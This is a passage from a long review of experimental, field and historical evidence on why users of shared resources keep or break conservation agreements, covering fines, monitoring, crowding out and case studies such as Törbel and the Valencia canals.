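In another set of sessions, players who already knew the game and the fines came back for what Ostrom calls a "constitutional convention". They could decide whether to have fines, how large the fines should be, and how many tokens each player should put in. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines of 10 cents to a dollar. These groups earned 93% of the possible surplus and had a defection rate of 4%. The two groups that did not adopt such an agreement earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%.

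The table gives Ostrom's figures for the 25-token game, except that the figure for the single discussion is the one Falk and colleagues quote.

| Condition | Share of the possible surplus | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | no agreement to break |
| One discussion | 55% | – |
| Discussion before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines alone | 39% (no gain after fees and fines) | no agreement to break |
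| One discussion, then fines | 85% (69% after fees and fines) | – |
| Group chose its own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Group could choose fines but did not | 56% | 42% |

The groups that chose their own fines had the same number of tokens as those that only talked, yet they defected less than a third as often, so a large temptation does not have to lead to many breaches. It is less clear how much the fines contributed. There were only six groups, all with previous experience, and the four that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap between 4% and 42% does not isolate the effect of fines.

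In 2010 Marco Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues tested fines in a more lifelike game, in which players moved figures around a shared screen to collect tokens in real time. An empty cell was more likely to grow a new token if the cells around it still held some, and if players collected every token, none grew back. Players were again willing to pay to punish one another, but punishment without communication did not increase the harvest. Communication did increase it, and some of the benefit lasted into later rounds in which players could no longer communicate.

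*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* goes further, reporting that fines raised neither cooperation nor the yield, even when players could also make informal agreements, and that groups that could talk did not need fines. This is hard to reconcile with the Indiana result that fines after a single discussion raised the yield to 85%. Fines may be most useful to people who cannot meet again to scold a defector. Overall, the later experiments favour the sceptics. Of seven common-pool experiments with peer fines up to 2021, only one found a substantial gain in efficiency.

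Peer punishment has worked better in public goods games, probably in part because in the usual version the group does best when players contribute everything they have, so anyone who holds something back is plainly free-riding. In the token game, the best number is somewhere between none and all. Players who have never discussed it may disagree about how much is too much, and a player who is fined may see the fine as an arbitrary attack unless an agreement has made clear what fines are for.

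### Misdirected punishment and revenge

If one player pays 20 cents to fine another 80 cents, the group loses a dollar. It gets the money back only if the offender, or someone who was watching, takes less in later rounds. Players in the Indiana experiments aimed most of their fines at the heaviest users. But some players who had been fined struck back at the lightest users, whom they suspected of fining them. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

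In public goods games, some players punish those who cooperate. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and it can make up a fifth or more of all punishment. Some of it is revenge and some is error, but a few players seem to want to end up ahead of the others, even at a cost to themselves. The fairness model that Falk and colleagues use leaves out this last motive, because it assumes that nobody enjoys being better off than the rest.

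Revenge becomes easier when players know who fined them and can fine them in return. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, compared individuals with teams of three who talked among themselves and decided together. When punished players could strike back, punishment did only modest good among both individuals and teams. Most players in public goods games have voted against allowing fines of this kind when experimenters gave them the choice.

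Punishing one kind of violation can also increase another. In a 1989 experiment by Paul Bell and colleagues, players could take too much from a common pool or steal what others had harvested. A higher chance of punishment for stealing reduced stealing but increased overuse, and a higher chance of punishment for overuse had the opposite effect. Similarly, if a fishery polices only the size of the catch, more crews might steal from their neighbours' traps.

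### Who sets the rule

The Indiana groups that chose their own fines had both a say in the rules and a way to enforce them. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, separated these two factors. They divided 160 students into 40 groups of four. Some groups voted on a conservation rule, while others received one from the experimenter. Only some groups of each kind could fine members who broke the rule. Later in the session, the experimenters took the fines away.

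Groups that had voted on the rule and could impose fines cooperated most, and they continued to do so after the fines ended. Groups with fines but no vote cooperated least, even less than groups that were given a rule by the experimenter and had no fines, and their cooperation fell further once the fines ended. DeCaro and colleagues interpret the harm done by fines without a vote as crowding out: people who might have kept a rule willingly stopped caring about it when someone else imposed and policed it.

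A vote without fines was not enough, because members on the losing side plundered the resource. Disappointed voters caused the same trouble in other experiments. A majority can adopt a limit that a large minority never accepted, but if nothing restrains the minority, the majority will probably soon abandon the limit too.

In questionnaires, members of the groups with both a vote and fines were the most likely to call the procedure fair and to feel secure, and they felt closest to one another. DeCaro and colleagues argue that these feelings led people to accept the rule as their own. That seems plausible, but cooperating successfully may also have made people think better of one another and of the procedure. The comparison between the four kinds of group is stronger evidence than the questionnaires.

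Weakly enforcing a rule imposed from above can be worse than not enforcing it. In 2018 Andreas Leibbrandt and John Lynham gave players individual quotas and varied the chance of a penalty for exceeding them. Quotas worked better with no penalty, or with a 50% chance of one, than with a 10% chance. When a penalty is unlikely, players may see overuse as a gamble they are free to take. Players also complied less when the quotas were less equal.

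Other experimenters have let groups vote on limits that the computer then enforced. Walker and colleagues (2000) found that groups that passed a proposal earned nearly all of the possible surplus, and that even groups that failed to pass one did better than before. Because no player could exceed a limit once it had passed, such experiments measure how willing people are to bind themselves, but can't show whether they would keep an agreement they could break.

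### Learning how to enforce a rule

If imposed fines do harm and fines without discussion are wasteful, groups have to learn to use fines well. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from regulatory failure*, studied how 288 students learned this in a nine-round game played for real money. In the first three rounds, some groups could neither talk nor fine one another. Others could do both, which the researchers call lax enforcement. A third set could fine one another but not talk, which was meant to expose them to abusive punishment.

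Half of the groups also received guidance based on restorative justice. According to DeCaro and colleagues, members of successful commons hold hearings where rule-breakers and enforcers can both explain themselves. Members also try to repair the relationship, change the rule if it is a bad one, and give a warning before imposing a penalty. In the experiment, the guidance prompted groups to discuss questions such as whether to use fines at all, and why.

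Groups that started without enforcement, or with talk and fines together, soon made voluntary agreements and cooperated moderately well. Because these agreements worked tolerably, the groups never found out how fines could have improved them. Groups that started with fines but no talk did worse at first. Those without guidance kept their first impression of fines and either abandoned them or used them crudely, while those with guidance learned to coordinate their fines and avoid overusing them, and cooperated better.

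Clumsy enforcement in the past can thus make people reject enforcement that would help them, although they can recover from it. It is unclear how much restorative justice itself contributed, because the comparison groups received no guidance at all. Any well-organised discussion of what fines are for might have had a similar effect. The guided groups also had an outsider to prompt them, which most users of a lake or forest do not have.

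The warnings in this study are a mild form of graduated sanctions, but the study combined them with other measures. To isolate the effect of graduation, an experimenter would have to give some groups penalties that rise with each offence and others a fixed penalty with the same average cost.

### Rule-followers and the state of the resource

Defection depends on the players themselves as well as on how much a breach pays, whether players can talk, and who made the rule. Kopelman and colleagues report that people who care mainly about their own gain, or about doing better than others, consistently harvest more than people who also care about what others get. Psychologists measure this attitude beforehand by asking people to make a series of choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger.

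Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2013), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, measured how willing people are to follow a rule that costs them money. In the task, a participant walks a figure across a screen past several red traffic lights. The rule is to wait at each light, but waiting reduces the participant's earnings, and nobody punishes those who walk on.

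The participants then shared a resource whose stock depended on how much they had left in the previous round. In theory, even selfish users will preserve the stock if it regrows fast enough, and they will run it down if it regrows slowly. But in the laboratory, groups preserved the resource only when it regrew quickly and they had enough rule-followers.

Because the traffic-light task came first, mistrust of the other group members cannot explain who waited and who walked on. Some people apparently already respect rules when they join a group. In *Why people follow rules* (2025), Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo found that a majority of participants followed an arbitrary and costly rule even when they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. This may be partly why 87% of choices in the 25-token game kept to the agreement. But enough people will break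 a costly rule to cause trouble in a group of eight.

Charles Pavitt and colleagues (2005) also found that fast regrowth helps. They compared a stock that grew by 20% between rounds with one that grew by 50%. Groups with the faster-growing stock came closer to the best possible earnings and shared the harvest more equally. When a resource grows slowly, users have to hold back more to sustain it, and it takes longer to recover if they take too much.

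The danger of losing a resource does not reliably make people careful. In a 1992 version of the token game, Walker and Gardner added a chance that the resource would be destroyed. The chance rose with the number of tokens players put into it, but below a certain level the group ran no risk. Players could have stayed in this safe zone indefinitely, and no one would have had a selfish reason to leave it. They used the resource less at first, but most groups eventually destroyed it. The players could not talk, so they could not agree to stay in the safe zone or find out whether others intended to.

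In the model by Schlüter and colleagues, abundance can also undermine cooperation. *Data on how abundance of resource inflows and punishment types* (Abatayo and Lynham, 2023) describes an experiment based on a closely related model. In groups of ten, 160 students in Hawaii chose between low and high effort while the resource received either a small or a large inflow. Those who chose low effort could then punish those who chose high effort, in some sessions by taking away tokens and in others only by sending a message that called the recipient greedy.

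A game ended when the computer drew a number above 75, so players did not know which round would be the last. This avoids the problem of a known final round, yet about 60% of all choices were for high effort. The students could not talk to one another, and on average neither token fines nor insults made restraint the norm. Every group had one of these two punishments, so the experiment can be used to compare them under scarcity and under plenty, but it cannot show how people would have behaved without punishment.

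### What students playing for small sums can show

A player who broke the agreement in the 10-token game gained about 36 points, or 36 cents. DeCaro and colleagues paid participants between $15 and $40 for a 90-minute session. People may keep a promise simply because breaking it would gain them so little. A defection rate of 5% or 13% in these games is therefore weak evidence of how many fishers would break a quota to meet a loan payment.

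Other features of the laboratory probably make defection more likely than it would be in a village. The players are strangers, their choices are often anonymous, and they will not need one another's help later. Their agreement is also at most an hour or two old. We cannot reliably tell how far these influences offset the effect of the small stakes, so laboratory defection rates are best used to compare conditions.

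The comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy. The same game gives very different results with and without discussion, and low stakes and student participants can't explain the difference because both conditions had them. Kopelman and colleagues cite research from 1999 which found that laboratory and field studies in several areas of psychology tend to agree on the direction and size of effects. This is encouraging, but the finding is about psychology in general, and a fine that works on students for an hour could still fail among neighbours with a long history of quarrels.

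*How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action*, by Martin, Timmons and Lunn, reviewed 165 sources in 2026 and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Games have improved the understanding of cooperation by reducing a problem to a simple conflict between individual and collective interests, but a problem like climate change is much more complex. The token game, for instance, has no outsiders, and no player risks going hungry. Players also know exactly what they agreed and how many tokens they put in, so they rarely make honest mistakes about the rule.

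These experiments also have not settled how much temptation matters relative to other causes. The comparison between 10 and 25 tokens suggests that it matters, and the groups that chose their own fines show that people can keep an agreement despite it. But experimenters have rarely raised the price of the resource mid-session, after a group has kept an agreement for a while, which would more closely resemble a sudden boom in the price of fish. Asking players before each choice what they expected the others to do would also help to separate greed from mistrust.

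## Experiments with fishers, foresters and villagers

In the late 1990s, economists began taking games like the students' token game to people who live from forests, fishing grounds and rivers. Unlike most students, these players know the kind of resource that the game imitates, and many have dealt with officials who set rules and rarely enforced them. They also know one another. Nearly three-quarters of the 100 water users who played a game in a Colombian river basin had lived in the area for over ten years (Hoffmann, Villamayor-Tomas and Lopez, 2023, *Analyzing group communication dynamics and content in a common-pool resource experiment*). The stakes are higher too, since villagers often earn a day's wages or more in a session of two or three hours.

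But the firewood in these games is still imaginary, and the experimenters soon leave. In a randomized trial, researchers change something in real life. For example, they draw lots to decide which villages will receive paid forest patrols, and a year later they compare those villages' forests with the forests of villages that received nothing. Unlike a game, a trial usually doesn't show who broke a rule or how much they gained, but it does measure how much of a real resource is left.

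### An outside rule and three minutes of talk

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) describes a firewood game played in 1998 with 112 people in three rural areas of Colombia. In two of the areas, cutting the forest harmed the rivers from which people drew almost untreated water. In the third, cutting mangroves for wood harmed the fish that people caught. In each round, eight players each chose how many months of the year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood, and worked for a wage the rest of the time. Firewood paid better than the wage, but the more the group collected, the worse everyone's water became.

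The group did best if everyone spent one month in the forest, which earned each player 645 points. Selfish players would each spend six months there and earn 155. If seven players kept to one month, the eighth could earn 891 by spending all eight months in the forest, 246 more than by also keeping to one month.

All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds in silence, and players averaged a little over four months in the forest. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five stayed silent, and the experimenters set a rule that nobody should spend more than one month in the forest. In each round, each of these players had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected, and offenders lost 100 points for each month over the limit. Someone who spent all eight months in the forest could expect to lose about 44 points, less than a fifth of the temptation. The researchers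 kept enforcement weak because the villagers were used to weak enforcement by the state. In theory, the fine would still help a little, because selfish players would cut back from six months to five and earn 268 points instead of 155.

The rule worked well at first, and the average fell below two months. By the last three rounds it had risen back to 4.13 months, the same as in the last three rounds before the rule, and after fines the players earned less than before (366 points a round instead of 403). The groups that could talk cut back from 4.39 months to 3.53 and stayed near that level. Their earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

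Cardenas and colleagues also compared each player's choice with the selfish one, meaning the number of months in the forest that would have earned that player the most, given what the others did. In the last three silent rounds before the rule, players in the regulated groups spent 3.5 fewer months in the forest than the selfish number, giving up income to their neighbours' benefit. In the last three rounds under the rule, the gap was only 1.7 months. In four of the five groups it had shrunk to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

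This is the crowding out that DeCaro and colleagues suspected in their student groups. The villagers began by holding back for one another's sake. Then an outsider set a limit and a fine for exceeding it. The villagers discovered that the fine was low and, from the totals announced after each round, that others were exceeding the limit too. They came to see breaking it as a gamble on the inspection rather than a wrong done to their neighbours. Once they stopped restraining themselves, only the fine held them back, and it was just strong enough to keep a selfish player to five months. The four groups ended up earning 296 points a round, down from 373 before the regulation.

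The fifth group, by contrast, kept close to the limit and earned 641 points. It had already been more restrained than the others before the rule took effect. With only five regulated groups, one exception matters a good deal. The experiment also had no comparison groups that continued without a rule and without talking. Restraint might have faded in those too, although it had held steady over the first eight rounds.

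Conditional cooperation could also explain much of the decline. Before the rule, a player who spent four months in the forest was not breaking any agreement. Afterwards, any total above eight months proved that somebody was cheating. A conditional cooperator would then have stopped cooperating, even if regulation had not changed their motives. Cardenas and colleagues suggested testing a rule combined with discussion among players, which would help separate the two explanations.

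### When outside fines help

In 2008 Juan Camilo Cárdenas, who co-wrote the firewood study, analysed another commons game with Carlos Rodríguez-Sickert and Ricardo Guzmán. They found that even low fines deterred overuse surprisingly well. They argued that a low fine prevents some breaches, which gives other players less reason to retaliate by taking more. When groups voted against having a fine, cooperation rose at first, apparently because the vote strengthened a shared norm, but then declined as violations provoked more violations.

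Outside rules have also worked better in other games. *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, by Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), cites two in which an imperfectly enforced outside rule reduced harvests about as much as talking did. According to *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources*, by Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues (2013), crowding out was less likely in Björn Vollan's 2008 experiments in southern Africa when outsiders enabled people to do something than when they restricted them, and compliance was higher when more people supported the rule.

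A small fine thus seems to help when most players already accept the limit and need protection from the few who don't. It does harm when players see the limit as imposed by someone else and the fine as the price of ignoring it. This pattern fits the student experiments in which fines worked best after a vote. But the games differ in so many details that acceptance can't be the whole explanation.

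Talking is not always an easy alternative, because meetings take time and travel. Hoffmann and colleagues made players pay for meetings. In half of the groups, everyone could talk once the group had raised 100 units, regardless of who had paid. In the other half, only those who paid a fee of 20 could join in. People paid more under the first arrangement. Under the second, meetings were more frequent but never included the whole group, so the people who most needed to hear about an agreed limit would have missed it. Less of the conversation was also about the conflict between individual and group interests.

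### Breaking rules they had voted for

If people resent rules from outside, letting them choose the rule might solve the problem. In 2007 Janssen and colleagues tested this in three Colombian and three Thai villages, and they later repeated the game with students in Bogotá and Bangkok. Five players shared a forest of 100 trees. Each could take up to five trees a round, and one new tree grew for every ten left standing. After ten rounds, the experimenters restored the forest and the players voted on a rule for the next ten. They could choose a quota of two trees each, or let only two players harvest per round, picked by lottery or by rotation. The experimenters threw a die each round, and an inspector came if it landed on six. Offenders had to return their harvest and give up three more trees, so someone who took five trees out of turn faced an expected penalty of only 1.3 trees.

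The rules protected the forest, which averaged 50 trees instead of 35, but players often broke them. When the rule prohibited harvesting, Colombian villagers harvested anyway 70% to 83% of the time, depending on the village. Thai villagers did so 43% to 65% of the time, and students in both countries did so just under half the time.

Colombian villagers who had chosen rotation were more likely to break the rule if they scored higher on a survey of trust in their neighbours. Their odds of breaking it roughly doubled with a rise of a tenth of the scale. Among Thai villagers who had chosen rotation, the odds fell by more than 40% with the same rise.

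Janssen and colleagues went back a year later to find out why. In the Colombian forestry village, people governed their land collectively and considered only their own rules binding. In the game, they had voted on a list of rules that the experimenters had written, so they seem to have treated the result as one more outside regulation. Villagers who trusted their neighbours could be confident nobody would hold a breach against them. In the Colombian fishing village, park authorities had regulated the fishery without consulting the fishers, who usually justified breaking official rules by convenience or necessity. Thai villagers, by contrast, obeyed a national ban on felling trees.

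The researchers do not regard this as crowding out. In the firewood game, compliance was high at first and then collapsed. These players, however, broke the rules often from the first round after the vote, and many apparently never intended to comply.

The trust result is tentative because it rests on 50 Colombians and 45 Thais, and the researchers found their explanation after seeing the data. The published formula for the trust score also gives the highest scores to people who say that their neighbours are dishonest and unhelpful. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers did calculate the score that way, the distrustful Colombians were the ones who broke the rule more.

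The rules suited this game poorly. A group that obeyed perfectly for ten rounds harvested 100 trees, while a group with no rule that stripped the forest as fast as possible harvested 115, and the best plan without a rule yielded 165. Trees still standing at the end earned the players nothing, so some of the rule-breaking may have been sensible. That would not explain why Colombian villagers broke the rules so much more often than students who faced the same payoffs.

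### Fishers and the risk of collapse

The students in Walker and Gardner's experiment mostly destroyed a resource they could have kept safe. Rocha, Schill and colleagues put 256 fishers from Colombia's Caribbean coast in a similar position (*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, 2020). Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish, and each fish caught was worth about 14 US cents. From the seventh round, some groups faced a climate event, after which the stock would barely recover if it fell below 28 fish. The event was certain for some of these groups, had a 50% chance of happening each round for others, and had an unknown chance, between 10% and 90%, for the rest.

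In all three conditions the fishers caught less than those who faced no such event, and they cut back most when the chance was 50%. The researchers also compared each catch with an equal share of what the group could take without pushing the stock too low. Because this share had shrunk along with the catch, the fishers were as cooperative as before by this measure.

Unlike the students, the fishers could talk to one another, and that may explain the difference better than their experience at sea. The coast has also had episodes of low oxygen that kill fish, so the fishers were familiar with the idea of a sudden collapse. No rule limited their catches, so the experiment shows how readily fishers hold back, but not whether they would keep to a quota when breaking it paid well.

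### From games to real harvests

In 2010 Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld compared the choices that members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia made in a game with how they managed their forests. To identify conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, they asked members how much they would contribute to a joint fund for each amount that another member might give. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more marketable trees per hectare. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling the forest, which is tiring, unpaid work that benefits every member.

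In the models discussed earlier, conditional cooperators respond to a breach by breaking the agreement themselves. In the Ethiopian forests they also looked for cheats, and so may have prevented breaches that would have led them to stop cooperating. But the study compared existing groups, and a thriving forest may itself make members more willing to cooperate.

In 2011 Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt studied people who fish for a living at a lake in Brazil. Fine-mesh nets and shrimp traps with small holes catch animals before they have grown or bred, which reduces later catches for everyone. People who contributed more in a public goods game used gear that let more young animals escape, as did those who were more patient when choosing between earlier and later rewards. Patience did not predict contributions in the game, which is unsurprising because choices in the game had no later consequences.

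This is some of the most direct evidence that impatience matters in a real commons, but it does not show that impatient people break agreements. Colin Clark's model implies that an impatient fisher would catch young shrimp even as the lake's sole owner, with no agreement to break. Impatience may also partly reflect a lack of money. Someone in debt could have good reason both to take the earlier reward and to use a finer net, and in that case credit might protect the shrimp better than teaching patience.

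How people behave in experimental games does not always predict how they behave outside them. Janssen and colleagues mention a 2012 study in Sierra Leone by Maarten Voors and others, who found no correlation between how people cooperated in an experiment and what they reported doing in real life.

### Community monitoring in six countries

One of Ostrom's design principles is monitoring by users, but communities that set up their own patrols may differ from others in many ways. In 2021 Slough, Rubenson and colleagues reported the results of six coordinated randomized trials in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. Researchers worked with charities and governments to introduce monitoring in 400 communities and collected the same data in 347 others. Bhumi Purohit's policy brief gives the details.

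| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
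| Uganda | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes trained local people to observe the resource and report what they found to their neighbours and, usually, to whoever managed it. The monitors received small payments and worked for at least a year. Researchers then measured pollutants in the water, the electricity that wells had used, or deforestation in satellite images.

On average, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource, and the reduction was largest where overuse had been worst. People also knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it. Their norms against damaging it and their willingness to help protect it did not change consistently.

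Much of the monitoring in Brazil never happened, whereas in each of the other five countries at least 80% of the communities kept up monitoring in every quarter of the year. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take up monitoring when their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating. Some communities also could not use the water-level sensors, and the organisations running the programme had a weaker local presence than in other countries.

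In Liberia, the monitoring went ahead but did not reduce forest use. Christensen, Hartman and Samii (2021), in *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia*, explain that chiefs made the important decisions, striking deals with loggers and other outside businesses, and that overuse by one household at another's expense was not the main problem. Only about a quarter of households had used the community forest for private economic activity in the previous three months, and 4% had seen a conflict between households over it in the past year. After the monitors began reporting, residents knew more, had more say in the rules and received more of the benefits from the chiefs' deals. But monitoring can only expose breaches of a limit, not make people want one, and about 30% of households wanted more small-scale logging, farming or commercial concessions in the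 forest.

The Ugandan villages were closer to the textbook case, with clear forest boundaries, rules against felling whole trees and graduated sanctions, but residents volunteered as monitors in only 8% of them. Eisenbarth and colleagues paid six residents in each of 60 villages to inspect paths through the forest every month and present their findings at a village meeting. Overall forest use did not fall. Villages with the programme appeared to lose less forest within the monitored area, by about 450 square metres per village. But in nearby areas with little or no monitoring, they lost about 12,600 square metres more than villages without the programme.

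Two villages with extreme losses nearby account for much of that figure, and when the researchers also counted trees on private land, the net effect was close to zero. Neighbouring villages outside the study may have done some of the extra felling, but at least part of it was probably displacement, with residents cutting in unmonitored areas. Compared with other residents, those who attended the forest meetings thought that neighbours were more likely to notice a breach and that penalties were more likely, but they were no more inclined to think that breaking the rules was wrong. The people who chose to attend may have differed from the rest to begin with, so this explanation is tentative.

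The threat in Peru came mainly from outsiders. *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring* (Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen, 2021) found less forest loss in villages with the programme, but the estimate was imprecise. Residents came to see the monitors as having authority over the forest. Paid patrols replaced volunteer ones, which had suffered because many people left the work to others. Purohit reports that residents' norms and willingness to help protect the forest declined in Peru but improved in Liberia. The decline in Peru looks a little like crowding out, though it may also be sensible to stop volunteering once someone else has the job.

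The modest average therefore combines places where monitoring addressed the problem with places where it hardly took place, addressed the wrong problem or moved the damage elsewhere. It also reflects only a single year of monitoring. The long-lived commons that Ostrom studied had monitors, but also sanctions, meetings and limits that the users had made themselves, often over generations. Kahsay, Bulte and colleagues (2023), in *Leadership accountability in community-based forest management*, point out that only the Costa Rican trial worked with formally established user groups. In much of the rest of the sample, there was no agreement among organised users for monitors to protect.

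### Who watches the leaders

Kahsay and colleagues ran their own trial among Ethiopian forest user groups, which do have such agreements. Each group has up to 30 members and exclusive use of a block of forest under a contract with the government, and loses its rights if it cuts more than 10% above the allowed amount. Patrols are compulsory, but group leaders have to organise them, and some leaders sell forest products on the side or keep the group's income for themselves. Nearly 70% of the groups had no committee to check on their leaders.

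The researchers randomly assigned groups to one of three programmes or to none. In one programme, members received training in monitoring the forest and could vote out a leader who performed badly. In the other two, government officials inspected more closely and either removed the worst leaders or gave the best ones a $60 solar panel. Monitoring by members had no effect on the forest, but monitoring by officials improved it because leaders worked harder to protect it and members then did more as well.

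In Ethiopia, outside enforcement strengthened people's own efforts instead of crowding them out. The officials pressed leaders to carry out an agreement that the group had already signed, whereas the inspector in the Colombian firewood game threatened ordinary villagers with a fine for breaking a limit they had no part in setting. Ordinary members in Ethiopia may also have found it hard to stand up to a powerful neighbour, even with an anonymous vote, which is a weakness of relying on users to monitor one another.

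Evidence from real forests and wells, as well as games, now supports monitoring, provided it covers the whole resource and reaches the people who control it. The evidence on trust and impatience is weaker because researchers have measured these traits but could not change them. Trust seems to help an agreement when members trust one another to keep it, but to harm it when they trust one another to ignore violations.

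## Case studies: commons that held and commons that broke down

A case study can follow one commons for years, or for centuries if it draws on archives. It can show what changed before the first breach, who committed it, and whether the other members punished, ignored or copied it. By contrast, a game lasts an afternoon, and the monitoring trials rarely identified who had broken a rule.

These case studies are limited by how they were chosen. Researchers tend to write about a village because its pasture has lasted 500 years or its fishery collapsed in one summer. By 1989 Ostrom and her colleagues knew of nearly 5,000 studies of commons. They selected those that drew on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the outcome, so the cases were informative but not representative. If a hundred other villages had the same rules as the long-lived ones in Ostrom's book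 and ruined their pastures anyway, readers would not know. Researchers who already know how a case ended can also find a cause for almost any outcome.

### Törbel: counting the cows

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Ostrom relies on the anthropologist Robert Netting, who found that its families own their fields and vineyards privately but share the forests and the high summer pasture. In 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate these commons. A 1517 rule, still in force when Netting studied the village, forbids anyone to send more cows to the pasture than he can feed over the winter. This stops a family from buying extra cattle in spring and fattening them at the others' expense.

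A local official fines anyone who sends too many cows to the shared pasture, and he keeps half of each fine. He has little investigating to do, because the village has to count the cows anyway. Herdsmen look after all the cattle together and make cheese from the milk, and each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent. Owners have little reason to hide a cow, because they would get no cheese for it.

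Timber works in much the same way. The village forester marks the trees that are ready, and teams from the eligible households cut them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks. Nobody may cut wood at any other time, so a villager felling a tree alone is plainly breaking the rule.

The fines for extra cows were substantial, but Ostrom doesn't say how large they were or how often people broke the rule. Törbel's survival shows only that the rule worked well enough. The village also limited the number of people with a claim on the pasture. Outsiders who bought land there did not gain grazing rights, and late marriage, celibacy and emigration slowed population growth until the nineteenth century.

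Later research by Tobias Haller and others shows that Törbel is not unusual, since Swiss commoners' organisations have managed alpine pastures for several centuries. Reports of overgrazing are rare, and in some of the reported cases several villages shared a pasture without joint rules.

### Valencia: pennies for stolen water

Cheating was more tempting on the irrigation canals around Valencia in Spain, where rain is scarce and a farmer whose crop was drying out could lose a great deal by waiting for his turn for water. The farmers have met to set their own rules since at least 1435, when 84 of them drew up regulations for two canals.

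When water is low, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. Each farmer opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. Nobody knows exactly how long the farmers ahead will take, so each farmer works near the canal as his turn approaches, where he can easily watch them. The farmer taking water would like a little longer and the next would like to start early, so each keeps the other from breaking the rules without spending extra time on it.

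Paid guards also patrol the canals. The farmers elect one of their own as syndic to supervise the guards, and he can lose his post if he handles the water unfairly. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside Valencia cathedral, with no lawyers and in front of many onlookers. The syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

In a severe drought, the crops most in need of water get priority, and the syndic increasingly decides how long each farmer may keep his gate open. A farmer whose crops are at risk can therefore get water sooner without breaking the rules, and officials who know the fields can check whether he needs it.

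The best figures on cheating come from Castellón, which had a similar system and whose books of fines survive for two years. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% were for taking water illegally, and the others were for harm such as flooding a road or wasting water. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once. One man, however, accused others of theft five times in 1486 and faced 13 accusations himself.

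Ostrom turns these figures into a rate. Roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, so the 200 or so recorded thefts came from 25,000 chances, a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only 3.2%. But this calculation assumes every turn was equally tempting, and in a wet fortnight hardly anyone had a reason to steal. If theft was worthwhile in only one round out of five, and all the recorded thefts happened in those rounds, the recorded rate for them would be 4%. Members did cheat, probably more often when they had more to gain, but the system survived for centuries.

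The fines were a few pennies at most, well below what the rules allowed. They varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Fines this small should have deterred almost nobody by the calculation in the theory section, but being caught had other consequences. A farmer caught with his gate open had to close it, so he lost much of the gain before anyone imposed a fine. He also suffered some humiliation in front of people he would meet at the canal for the rest of his life. Ostrom adds that if a usually honest farmer broke the rules in a desperate week, a harsh fine might only have made him resentful.

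Watching the canal also helped farmers who were willing to keep the rule as long as others did, because standing near the gate let them see whether others were keeping it.

Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that the work of Arthur Maass, Glick and Ostrom on Valencia's canals needs updating.

### Puerto Peñasco: how a reserve was lost in two months

*Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes an agreement that fell apart in Puerto Peñasco, a Mexican port on the Gulf of California, while a researcher was living there. A cooperative of 22 divers collected rock scallops and black murex snails. In 2002 the divers closed about 30% of their fishing grounds, in two areas near the coast and around San Jorge Island. They chose the sites themselves, and Cudney-Bueno and other researchers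 helped them monitor the results.

The cooperative banned fishing in the reserves and closed the snail season in early summer. Members also had to help with monitoring, contribute money and attend meetings. The formal penalties included taking away a member's boat for a time or expelling him, but the divers rarely went that far. They usually relied on shame. Being known as an accuser was about as bad as being known as a cheat, so members often reported a breach at a meeting without naming the culprit. The culprit then assumed that at least one other person knew. Only older, respected divers accused people directly.

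Monitoring took little effort here too. People could see the coastal reserves from the shore or from the permitted fishing areas. A trip to the island took preparation and usually a night away, so others soon knew who had gone. Taking a rock scallop leaves half of its shell attached to the reef, and the bright white inner side is easy to spot. False rumours of poaching were common, but the divers who monitored each site could report at the next meeting that its shellfish were still there.

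Between the summer of 2002 and the spring of 2004, the researchers confirmed 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips, or about 0.65%. The stocks recovered quickly. The density of young scallops rose by up to 41% in the coastal reserves and 21% in the areas that remained open to fishing. The edible muscle of the scallops that divers landed was about 20% heavier than before. In interviews in March and April 2004, over 85% of the divers reported benefits from the reserves.

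The recovery made poaching more profitable for everyone, including the members. But they had kept to the rules for two years while the island's shellfish multiplied, so the larger temptation alone was not enough to make them defect.

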